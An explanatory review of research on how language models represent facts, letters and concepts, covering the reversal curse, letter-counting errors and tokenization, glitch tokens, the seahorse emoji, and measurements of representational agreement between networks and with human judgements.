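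Masked training on "A is B" gives LLaDA practice at filling the gap in "? is B", but the test is "B is ?", with the gap on the other side, so this practice does not fully explain LLaDA's success. The one-layer theory of Jeon and colleagues suggests why the practice carries over. In their model, the support that B gives to the answer A is the product w · Y(B→A), where w is again attention and Y(B→A) is a stored number. Word order affects w but not Y(B→A), so training on "? is B" raises a number that the model can reuse for "B is ?".

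They tested this by changing how one-layer networks encode position. When information about position could leak into the stored evidence, reverse accuracy on ten-token sequences was 11.5%. It was 43.1% with RoPE, the usual method in current language models, and 99.8% with ALiBi, in which position only adds a fixed adjustment to the attention. A left-to-right network scored 0%.

The network uses the same route from B to A for two word orders, but it needs a separate entry for the route from A to B. Y(A→B) and Y(B→A) are still different numbers, so the fact is not stored just once. This fits the conclusion of Coda-Forno and colleagues.

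Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion about the full-sized models. They hid the relevant words from LLaDA, then restored its internal activity one piece at a time to see which pieces recovered the right answer. The first layer mixes the wording of the relation into the representation of whichever person or thing is visible, and the next few layers use this mixture to look up the answer. On this account, the model looks up Tom Cruise's mother with a blend of "Tom Cruise" and "mother" rather than a general representation of Tom Cruise.

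They also changed facts inside the models. Their method starts from one statement but writes a separate entry for each direction. It raised accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream, while editing methods designed for left-to-right models raised it by less than three percentage points. If a model stored a fact once, around a representation of each person, correcting it in one direction should largely correct it in the other. Together with the tracing results, the success of the two-entry edit makes it more likely that the models store their own facts separately for each direction, but it doesn't prove it.

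### Linking two descriptions of the same person

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got a left-to-right model to reverse facts by adding statements that are true by definition. For an invented couple, Alice and Bob, the training data taught the model three things:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (This appeared six times.)
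- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The test questions took the form "Who is Bob's wife?" A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered about half of them correctly, compared with almost none when it had learned only that Alice's husband is Bob.

One possible explanation is that the model learns to give the same name for "Alice's husband" and "Bob", which encourages it to treat them alike. What it has learned about the wife of "Alice's husband" can then carry over to "Bob". Of all the remedies, this comes closest to giving a left-to-right model one concept that it can reach through two descriptions. It is consistent with the finding that the answer must have been a target in training, because the second statement trains the model to predict "Alice" as somebody's wife.

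The effect is fragile. When Ma and colleagues used the plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse, and about 60% of its answers gave Bob as the wife of Bob. Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from nearly 100% when each name was a number that fitted into one token to about 50% for names of two tokens and 10% for names of three. This supports Wang and Sun's view that much of the difficulty is in turning the pieces of a name into a stable representation of a person.

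### Facts that recent models already know

Recent commercial models do much better on real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the rest of the text when given the article up to the point where the answer appeared. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When asked about stored facts without the article, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the direction of the original text and 74% in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

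The gap may be even smaller in newer models. But a high score on reverse questions doesn't show that a model has learned to reverse facts. Wikipedia facts tend to appear in many places on the web, often in both orders, so GPT-5 may have learned each direction separately. The experiment with Qwen 3.5 ruled this out by using facts the model had seen in only one order, and it almost always failed to reverse them. That model was small and had to answer immediately, so the experiment can't show how a frontier model would do with newly learned facts and time to reason.

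Calderon and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions, and found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. They take this to mean that models hold the association in both directions and have trouble only with recalling it. A simpler explanation is that models can use the direct association to check each option. Suppose a model has stored only that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. If it is asked which band played its first gig there, and Oasis is one of four options, it can answer correctly by recalling where each band first played, without having stored an association from the club to the band.

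Reasoning could help in the same way, if the model thinks of likely bands and checks each one. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find a fact it has stored, because it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models optimised for reasoning had failed to recall, and far fewer of the facts they had not stored. Checking candidates would produce the same pattern, because it works only if the model has stored the forward fact.

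### Backward recall in people

People also find some things harder to recall backwards. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly from Z to A, and Berglund and colleagues cite several experiments in which people recalled sequences less well in reverse. In one of them, changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, and some psychologists believe that forward and backward recall depend on different mechanisms. Other primates often fail to transfer what they have learned from one order of events to the reverse order.

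Reversing a fact means getting from one item to another, so paired-associate learning is a better comparison than reciting digits backwards, which requires keeping track of a whole sequence. In paired-associate experiments, people study pairs of items, then see one item and try to supply its partner. Learning vocabulary is an everyday version of this. An English speaker may understand "pamplemousse" on a French menu but be unable to recall it when asked for the French word for grapefruit.

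Calderon and colleagues draw a similar parallel with the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people are sure they know a word but cannot produce it until they think of related things. They claim only that people and models can both store something and fail to retrieve it, not that models remember as people do.

The vocabulary learner has the concept of a grapefruit, so trouble in one direction doesn't show that a concept is missing, in a person or in a network. GPT-3's failure does look alien in how complete it was. After the model had read each fact in 30 wordings, the right name was still no more probable than a random one. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no ordering effect this stark in people, but they did not give people the same task. A fair comparison would have volunteers memorise facts about the invented celebrities in one order and then answer questions in the other. It would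 also need to measure small gains, such as choosing the right name from a list slightly more often than chance, because the models did not show even those.

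## Letter-counting errors and what tokenization hides

Unlike reversing a fact, counting the r's in "strawberry" seems to take no memory, because a person can look at the word in the question and count. A language model can't do this because it never receives the letters.

Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, save computation by grouping letters together. A model writes one token at a time, and each one takes a lot of computation. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, the answer "The capital of Spain is Madrid" takes 25 predictions letter by letter but only six in tokens. If every word had its own token, the model would choose among far too many options at each step, so designers compromise by giving tokens to the most common runs of letters. GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens. "Measurement" is a single token, while "organizing" is split into "organ" and "izing".

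The model looks up an embedding for each token and calculates with that. A token's code number contains no information about its spelling, just as a telephone number contains none about the spelling of its owner's name.

### Adding up the letters in each token

The count is still recoverable. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives a short proof. Let N(x) be the number of r's in a piece of text x. For the three tokens that GPT-4 receives,

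N("strawberry") = N("str") + N("aw") + N("berry") = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

The same holds for any letter, any word and any way of splitting the word into tokens, because each letter falls inside exactly one token. When "strawberry" is in capitals and follows an apostrophe, GPT-4 receives "'S", "TR", "AW", "B" and "ERRY", and the r's add up to 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 3. Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could store the letter counts of every token and add them up. Boman shows only that this is possible, and reports no experiments. People can also get the sum wrong. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* lists the tokens as "str", "raw" and "berry", with one, one and two r's, which makes four instead of three.

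A model has to learn the spelling of its tokens from text that rarely spells anything out. Rabe and colleagues point out that GPT-4's vocabulary contains 11 versions of "apple", with different capitalization and surrounding characters, and the model has to learn the spelling of each.

To test how much it matters that tokenization hides spelling, researchers trained two models with about 800 million parameters on the same text in the same order. One had ordinary embeddings. In the other, each embedding also contained information about the token's letters and their positions. With this information, accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. Asked about "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the other answered 3. Hidden spelling therefore causes some of the errors, but the model with spelling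 information still got nearly three quarters of the counting questions wrong, so small models, at least, have some other difficulty.

### Which words models get wrong

*CharBench* tested seven models, none newer than 2024, on strings of 4 to 10 letters and told them to reply with only a number. On average they were right 77.3% of the time when counting a letter, 43.6% when locating its first occurrence and 32.4% when locating its last. The table shows how strongly correct counting correlated with various properties of the question. A negative number means models did worse as the property increased.

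| Property | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| How often the letter occurs | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Average letters per token | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Tokens mattered more for locating letters. GPT-4o's accuracy at locating a letter's first or last occurrence correlated most strongly with the length of the token containing that letter (−0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last).

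The weak correlations for counting don't rule out tokenization as a cause of the errors. The model receives no letters however a word is split into tokens, so comparing words with more and fewer splits can't show how much hiding the letters affects counting.

The stronger correlation, with how often the letter occurs, may partly reflect guessing. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answered "1" would often be right and would fail exactly when a letter repeats. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models with 2 to 9 billion parameters 10,000 letter-counting questions whose correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Most models scored near 33%, the rate expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave one fixed answer, usually "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

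*CharBench* also found that different models made their counting errors on almost entirely different words. If the models shared an alien concept of a letter, we would expect more overlap. But errors in finding a letter's last occurrence overlapped substantially, and models tended to give a position too far along the word.

### Spelling a word without using the spelling

In *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma2-9B to spell 814 English words that are each a single token. It spelled 97.4% of them correctly. But when asked whether a word contained a given letter, it often wrongly answered yes. For some letters, these false alarms outnumbered correct detections by about ten to one.

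That ratio exaggerates the problem for rare letters. Suppose only ten of the 814 words contain a "j", and the model finds all ten but also reports a "j" in an eighth of the others. It would have about 100 false alarms and ten correct detections, yet classify about 88% of the words correctly. The inconsistency is still real. Llama 3.1 8B spelled "hello" correctly, but when asked whether the word contains an "a", it answered yes before checking, then went through five letters, noting that none was an "a", and concluded that "a" was the fifth letter.

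*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) helps explain how a model can spell a word without having its letters readily available. Hiraoka and Inui trained probes to identify the letters of a token from the activity of four models with about 7 billion parameters. The probes identified the first letter from the embedding alone over 80% of the time in three of the models, but did worse with each later letter. As a model spelled out a word, the next letter became much easier to detect from a certain layer onwards, a little before the halfway point in Llama 3 8B.

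The model therefore seems to work out many of the letters as it goes, with the earlier ones already written down. Similarly, many people can sing their national anthem but would have to run through it to say whether it contains a particular word.

The experiments in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* also suggest that models contain more information about spelling than they use. GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 15.25% of 7,790 words. After fine-tuning on counting r's in a different set of words, it miscounted 0.74%. Its error rate for m also fell, from 11.8% to 1.6%, although the fine-tuning covered only r. Learning how many r's a token contains doesn't reveal how many m's it contains, so GPT-4o probably already had much of the information about m's and learned to use it.

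But errors with the letter "a" hardly changed, falling from 13.0% to 12.6%. Fine-tuning on "a" did help with the other two letters, reducing errors to 8.4% for "r" and 4.9% for "m". A child who learns to count r's can also count a's, whereas training GPT-4o on one letter only sometimes improved its counting of others.

### Where the count gets lost

Datta and colleagues trained probes to detect how many times a letter occurred, using the internal states of their models. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy was above 90% for individual tokens in the early layers and above 80% at the last token of the word. It was below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. Probes could detect the right count even when the model then gave the wrong one.

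The researchers then decoded the activity at each layer as if it were the last, to see which answer it made most likely. The final layers shifted probability away from the right count and towards the model's usual answer. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern. Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the right answer and then suppress it.

The probes may have made the models look better at counting than they are. Long words tend to have more repeated letters, so a probe that detects only a word's length can often guess the count. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Character Information in Language Models*, which tested 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters. In their original counting test, word length alone predicted the answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always choosing the most common answer.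 Probes beat the best guess from such shortcuts in only two models. When they chose words that made most of the shortcuts useless, probes beat the best guess in 14 models.

Models seem to carry some information about the count, but high probe accuracy overstates how much. Datta and colleagues used different words for training and testing, which prevents a probe from memorising words but not from using their length. "Suppression" may also be too strong a word, because the most common answer is a reasonable guess if the internal evidence about a count is weak.

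Acharya and colleagues also separated what a model stores with a word from what it computes in response to a question. They put each word in a sentence with no question, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", and probed the activity at the word itself. In all 16 models, the probes could detect the word's first, last and most frequent letters better than shortcuts would allow. About 70% of this information was already in the embeddings. Some of it may reflect familiar endings rather than spelling, since a probe trained on one word ending in "ing" can recognise that ending in another.

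When the prompt asked about the last letter, more information about it appeared in the later layers, at the point where the model answers. This increase was larger in bigger models, while the information stored with the word did not reliably grow with model size. The last letter was easier to detect at the word than at the answer in the smallest model, but the reverse was true in Phi-4, one of the largest. Larger models seem better at retrieving or working out spelling on request, although the probes can't show which they do. The researchers found no reliable growth of this kind for counting, so the result doesn't refute what Datta and colleagues say about counts.

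### Spelling the word before counting

In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues tried variants of the strawberry question on leading models that could answer the original. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 each failed on a variant, and Gemini failed when the word had an extra r and the question contained a stray parenthesis. The researchers selected these examples, but say they needed only a few attempts to find them. In January 2026, they found signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself, so a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can count letters.

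In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used made-up words to make memorised answers less useful. Their main study was about online shopping, but they first asked six commercial models five counting questions, 100 times each, with reasoning switched off and then on. One question was how many w's are in "waspbewwy". They also recorded how often each model wrote out the letters in its visible answer.

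| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Spelled the word out, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 5.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 0.4% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 67.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overall accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3% when reasoning was turned on. GPT-5.4 went from 0 to 100 correct answers out of 100 on "waspbewwy". Every model usually spelled the word out before answering when reasoning was on. The Claude models had no room to improve because they usually spelled words out even with reasoning off.

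This fits the idea that writing the letters down solves the problem by turning each letter into something the model can read back. It doesn't prove it, because reasoning might help in other ways and five questions are a small sample. GPT-5.4 also counted the s in "laspbelly" correctly 99 times out of 100 with reasoning off, even though it almost never wrote the letters out. Boman proposes a cleaner test: inserting a correct or slightly corrupted spelling before the answer and checking whether the model's count matches that spelling.

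A model can also make mistakes when it spells a word out. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) includes the reasoning of a model that first puts the length of "strawberry" at eight letters, then spells it "s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r" and counts nine. It writes the correct spelling and counts ten only after further attempts.

These results make letter counting poor evidence that models have an alien concept of number. When the letters are written out, recent models nearly always count them correctly. People can't count letters at a glance either, and Halimeh and colleagues note that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the task as an example of effortful thinking. Most of us would have to guess if we heard the word "independence" and had to say immediately how many e's it has.

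There is a better case that models and readers have different concepts of a letter. Readers see words as made of letters, but a model receives "r" as one token and "berry" as another, and must learn how they are connected, just as it must learn that Paris is in France. It can therefore use that connection in some tasks but not others, as Gemma2-9B did when it spelled words correctly but reported letters that weren't in them. The difference is in how the concepts of a letter and a word are related, and much of it comes from the input, as with the black-and-white camera.

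### Glitch tokens

Most tokens occur often enough in training for a model to learn what they mean, but a few do not. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes glitch tokens as vocabulary entries that cause erratic, incoherent or policy-violating output when they appear in a prompt. It cites a survey of 182,517 tokens across seven models. It attributes glitch tokens to training text in which they occur too rarely for the model to form stable embeddings. A username, for example, could be common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model.

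Researchers can detect glitch tokens by their effects inside a model. One method is to search for tokens that leave the model especially uncertain about what comes next. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes another method, which relies on the finding that glitch tokens produce unusual patterns of attention and of activity in the middle layers.

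A person who meets an unknown word can still read it aloud, copy it or guess its meaning from its parts. A model that receives a glitch token gets only a code number that rarely appeared in its training data, and it can't see the letters. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that splits the affected text into different tokens without changing the model's weights. If a model can handle the same text in familiar pieces, the fault was in one vocabulary entry and not in the model's grasp of what the text refers to.

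A glitch token is therefore weak evidence of an alien concept, because the model has almost no concept of it to compare with ours. It does show that people and models differ in what counts as a word. We recognise written words by their letters, so we can recognise a word even if we have never seen it before. A model has to learn each token separately, and what it learns about other tokens may not help with one that rarely appeared in its training data.

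### The seahorse emoji

No seahorse emoji exists, but in 2025 people noticed that GPT-5, Claude and other chatbots said one did. The models seem to have the concept but no token for it. When users asked ChatGPT about the emoji, its replies could become long and confused, which Futurism's *In Its Confusion* called "stammering".

An explanation by Brian Huang, quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, begins with how a model chooses its next token. The last layer produces a list of numbers, h, and every token t in the vocabulary has its own list, u(t). The model scores each token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

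score(t) = h · u(t)

Tokens whose lists point in nearly the same direction as h get high scores. To write a fish emoji, the model needs an h that roughly combines "fish" with "emoji", and the vocabulary has a match for it. The model combines "seahorse" with "emoji" in the same way, but nothing in the vocabulary matches, so a different token gets the highest score. The model then processes its own output as part of the text so far. That may be why it keeps correcting itself in some replies, since there is still no matching token when it tries again.

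In an analysis quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Theia Vogel notes that many people also hold the false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. Models may have learned this from them, or both may have generalised from the many other sea animals that do have emojis. A proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018. A person who looked for the emoji on a phone would soon find that it was missing, but a model can't look through its own vocabulary in this way.

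The evidence comes from informal analyses of a few models, and it would be stronger if researchers changed the internal "seahorse" part and showed that the output changed to match. But if the explanation is right, the strange output comes from the last step, where the model turns its internal state into an answer. In that case, judging by the output alone, we might think the model was confused about what a seahorse is, even though its internal state combined the same two ideas that a person would.

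## Direct measurements of how far representations agree

Errors are indirect evidence about concepts. Researchers can also compare the internal activity of two networks directly, or compare which things a model and a person treat as similar.

### Comparing networks without matching their neurons

One network may represent a picture with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other. Researchers therefore give both networks the same items, calculate how similar each network's activity is for every pair of items, and compare the two sets of similarities. In the same way, you can check whether two maps agree, even if they have different scales and one is upside down, by comparing the relative distances between towns. To compare an image network with a language model, researchers use captioned pictures, giving the picture to the image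 network and the caption to the language model.

A simple measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item i, find its k nearest neighbours in network A, which form the set N_A(i), and in network B, which form N_B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose each network places five items along a line, at these invented positions:

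| Network | Wolf | Husky | Poodle | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Language model | 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 12 |

The image network places the husky nearest the wolf, which it resembles, while the language model places it nearest the poodle, since both are dogs. With k = 1, the networks agree on the nearest neighbour of every item except the husky, so the overlap is 4/5, or 0.8. With k = 2, the husky's neighbours are the wolf and the poodle in both networks, and the other items' neighbours also match, so the overlap is 1. If neighbours were chosen at random, the expected overlap for n items would be k/(n − 1), which here is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2.

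Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all the similarities at once. First subtract the average activity from the activity for each item. The similarity of two items is then the sum of the products of their matching numbers. If A_ij and B_ij are the similarities of items i and j in the two networks,

CKA = Σ A_ij B_ij / √(Σ A_ij² × Σ B_ij²)

CKA is 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation, reflection and overall size. For the five items it is 0.97, because the wide gap between animals and vehicles dominates the sums and the difference in the husky's position barely affects them. Two representations can therefore have a high CKA even if they differ in which item is closest to the husky.

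### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different tasks, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should learn a model of the world that produced both.

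"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why networks' representations converge: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

They also prove convergence for an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occur close together in time from observations that don't. If a and b are two observations, the best representation for this task satisfies

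similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Because pictures and descriptions correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for both, and so are the similarities. In a check with real data, Huh and colleagues worked out the similarities of colours from how often they occur together in photographs, and compared them with similarities learned from text. Both gave roughly the layout of colours in human perception.

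Their main evidence comes from larger networks. Among 78 image networks, those that performed well on a range of tasks had representations more similar to one another than those that performed badly. The team then compared language models with image networks on Wikipedia pictures and their captions, checking how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. Better language models agreed more with the image networks. Longer captions also increased agreement, perhaps because short captions leave out much of what the picture contains.

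The highest overlap was 0.16, well above the chance rate of about 0.01 but far below 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. They also acknowledge that a picture can't express a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse. Their proof does not cover such cases. The choice of measure also mattered from the beginning. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes Huh and colleagues' remark that CKA showed only "a very weak trend".

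### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that unrelated networks can look more alike as they get bigger. The CKA score expected by chance increases with the number of values in each representation relative to the number of items, because longer lists of numbers can match by accident in more ways. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper networks allow more comparisons, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers, for example, give 768 comparisons.

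To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and again took the best score over all pairs of layers. They repeated this many times and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded. If s is the score with the right captions, the calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

With a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, for example, the calibrated score is 0.15/0.75, or 0.2.

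Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a language model and an image network, using 1,024 pictures and captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85, because chance overlap is the same for networks of every size. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but found little evidence that they are converging on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

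### Adding more pictures

The surviving evidence for local agreement came from only 1,024 items. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other vehicle, so an image network and a language model can agree because there is no closer match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept about a thousand items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. There, the nearest neighbour in an image network might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car.

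| Neighbours compared | Overlap with 1,024 items | Overlap with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest one | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Nearest ten | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Overlap between two image networks, or between two language models, was still 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of a million or more items, so the measure itself worked at that size. Overlap between pictures and captions also remained stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at one per hundred items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image networks and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

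To test whether agreement with image networks keeps rising as language models improve, they also reran the original experiment on 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models fell below the trend and their agreement with image networks levelled off. The trend partly continued when they used the original measures, language prediction and common sense. They held the image networks fixed, so agreement might rise further with a better image network.

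Short captions could explain the missing detail, so the team had a model describe ImageNet photographs in up to several hundred words. Agreement rose with length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between two image networks when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% by a stricter measure, the rank correlation between two networks' full sets of distances. As with the five items on a line, CKA mostly reflected the few largest divisions.

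One result fits less well with the split between broad categories and details. Within single ImageNet categories, rank agreement between pictures and captions was 77% to 85% of the agreement between two image networks, a higher share than for the whole collection. The share may be higher partly because image networks also agree less with each other within a category. Still, the result suggests that the mismatch isn't confined to small differences between similar things.

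### Shared links with different lengths

Gröger and colleagues had compared measures based on which items are neighbours with measures that use every distance. The two kinds differ both in whether they are local or global and in whether they use distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate these differences with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. For the five items above, both networks give the same tree, running from wolf to husky to poodle to car to truck. All four links match, even though two of them differ in length between the networks.

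In a similar sample of 204 pairs of networks, the share of links in common also rose with the networks' ability after calibration, and it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. You et al. infer that networks converge on global structure as well as local neighbourhoods.

They then gave less credit to shared neighbours and links whose lengths differed. If d_A and d_B are the lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, the credit is

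exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where τ now sets how much difference the test tolerates. With τ = 1, a link three times as long in one network as in the other gets a third of the credit. At this setting, neighbour overlap kept 85.6% of its original score and tree overlap kept 83.0%. With τ = 0.1 they kept 39.2% and 34.9%, and with τ = 0.01 less than 6%.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a stricter test gives less credit for any mismatch. The result at τ = 1 suggests that the distances to shared neighbours typically differ by about 17%, which is a modest difference. It is more significant that the advantage of more capable networks shrank as the test became stricter. Their representations seem to agree more about which items belong together, but the agreement about distances does not seem to improve as much.

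### Whether the four studies disagree

Some of these conclusions may be compatible, because two networks can pass a weak test of agreement and fail a stronger one. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) arranges the tests by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes it must also pass the other. The strongest test is exact agreement on all distances. It implies agreement on the order of the distances, which implies agreement on neighbours and on spanning trees. Two networks can agree on neighbours but not on spanning trees, or on spanning trees but not on neighbours.

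On this account, Huh and colleagues claimed the strongest kind of agreement but supported it mainly with neighbour overlap, one of the weakest kinds. Koepke and colleagues also used neighbour overlap, but they tested finer distinctions, because an item's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024.

Shi and colleagues measured this effect with collections of 256 to 16,384 pictures. Each time the collection doubled, the overlap between image networks and language models fell to about 67% of its previous value. The overlap between two image networks fell to about 86%, and the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points fell to about 99%. Overlap due to chance would halve each time. So the fall comes at least partly from the finer scale, but image networks and language models also differ on fine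 distinctions more than two image networks do. This largely supports Koepke and colleagues' description of what the networks share.

The overlap between minimum spanning trees is weak evidence of global agreement, because it mostly repeats the overlap between nearest neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the networks that Shi and colleagues tested, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared.

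Their most important objection concerns the calibration that had removed the trend in CKA. When Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, the highest chance score usually came from the layers whose activity varies in the most independent directions. Those need not be the layers that match best with the right captions. If this chance score grows faster with size than the real one, calibration can erase or reverse a real trend. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with image networks in four families of models:

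| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With one layer chosen in advance, either the middle or the last, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. The paper concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't give either side much support. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. Results also depended on how the activity was rescaled before it was compared. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, one common method gave trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, while another gave −1.00 and −0.92. Because this choice can reverse the trend, we can't confidently extrapolate it to much more capable systems.

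We know more about how much today's networks agree than about whether that agreement is rising or falling. Image networks and language models agree well above chance on broad categories, but much less on which items are closest to each other. Shi and colleagues also tested whether the networks rank the distances between items in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them. In all 136 pairs they examined, allowing for such stretching explained almost none of the remaining mismatch, so the networks differ in which items they represent as more alike.

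### From agreement between networks to agreement with people

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show that they agree with people. Networks often learn from overlapping collections of text and pictures, and separately trained networks pick up some of the same faint patterns that people don't perceive. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make systems' representations more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

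*Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions of activity in image networks. It found that some recur across networks with very different designs and tasks, including some that reflect meaning. These recurring dimensions are good candidates for dimensions that humans share.

To include people in the comparison, psychologists use the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Whether two objects seem alike can depend on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which belong together as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. The largest collection of these judgements, called THINGS, covers 1,854 objects. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization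 for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports that it contains 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same task to ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images, and collected 4.7 million judgements. They then found a small set of 66 properties that predicted the models' choices, and scored each object on each property. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), many of the properties were easy to interpret, such as being related to animals or having a fine-grained pattern. The resulting arrangement of objects aligned strongly with the human one, and with activity in brain areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reported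 that models that take images as well as text made choices more consistent with people's.

This is better evidence of shared concepts than agreement between networks, since the 1,854 objects cover much of everyday life and nobody chose them to suit the models. But the models learned from text in which people describe what objects are like, so the evidence is less independent than it looks. A model could reproduce human similarity judgements by learning how people talk, even if it would not have grouped the objects that way on its own.

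People often disagree about the odd one out, which limits how well any model can predict an individual's choice. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates this limit at 67.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Representations from language models predicted human choices but stayed below the limit, so disagreement among people does not explain all of the models' errors.

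Part of the gap may come from what text leaves out. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared people's and language models' representations of about 4,400 concepts. They found that models trained without sensory experience captured the features of concepts that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not those that do. For example, a model can learn from text that a rose is a romantic gift, but it has no experience of how one smells.

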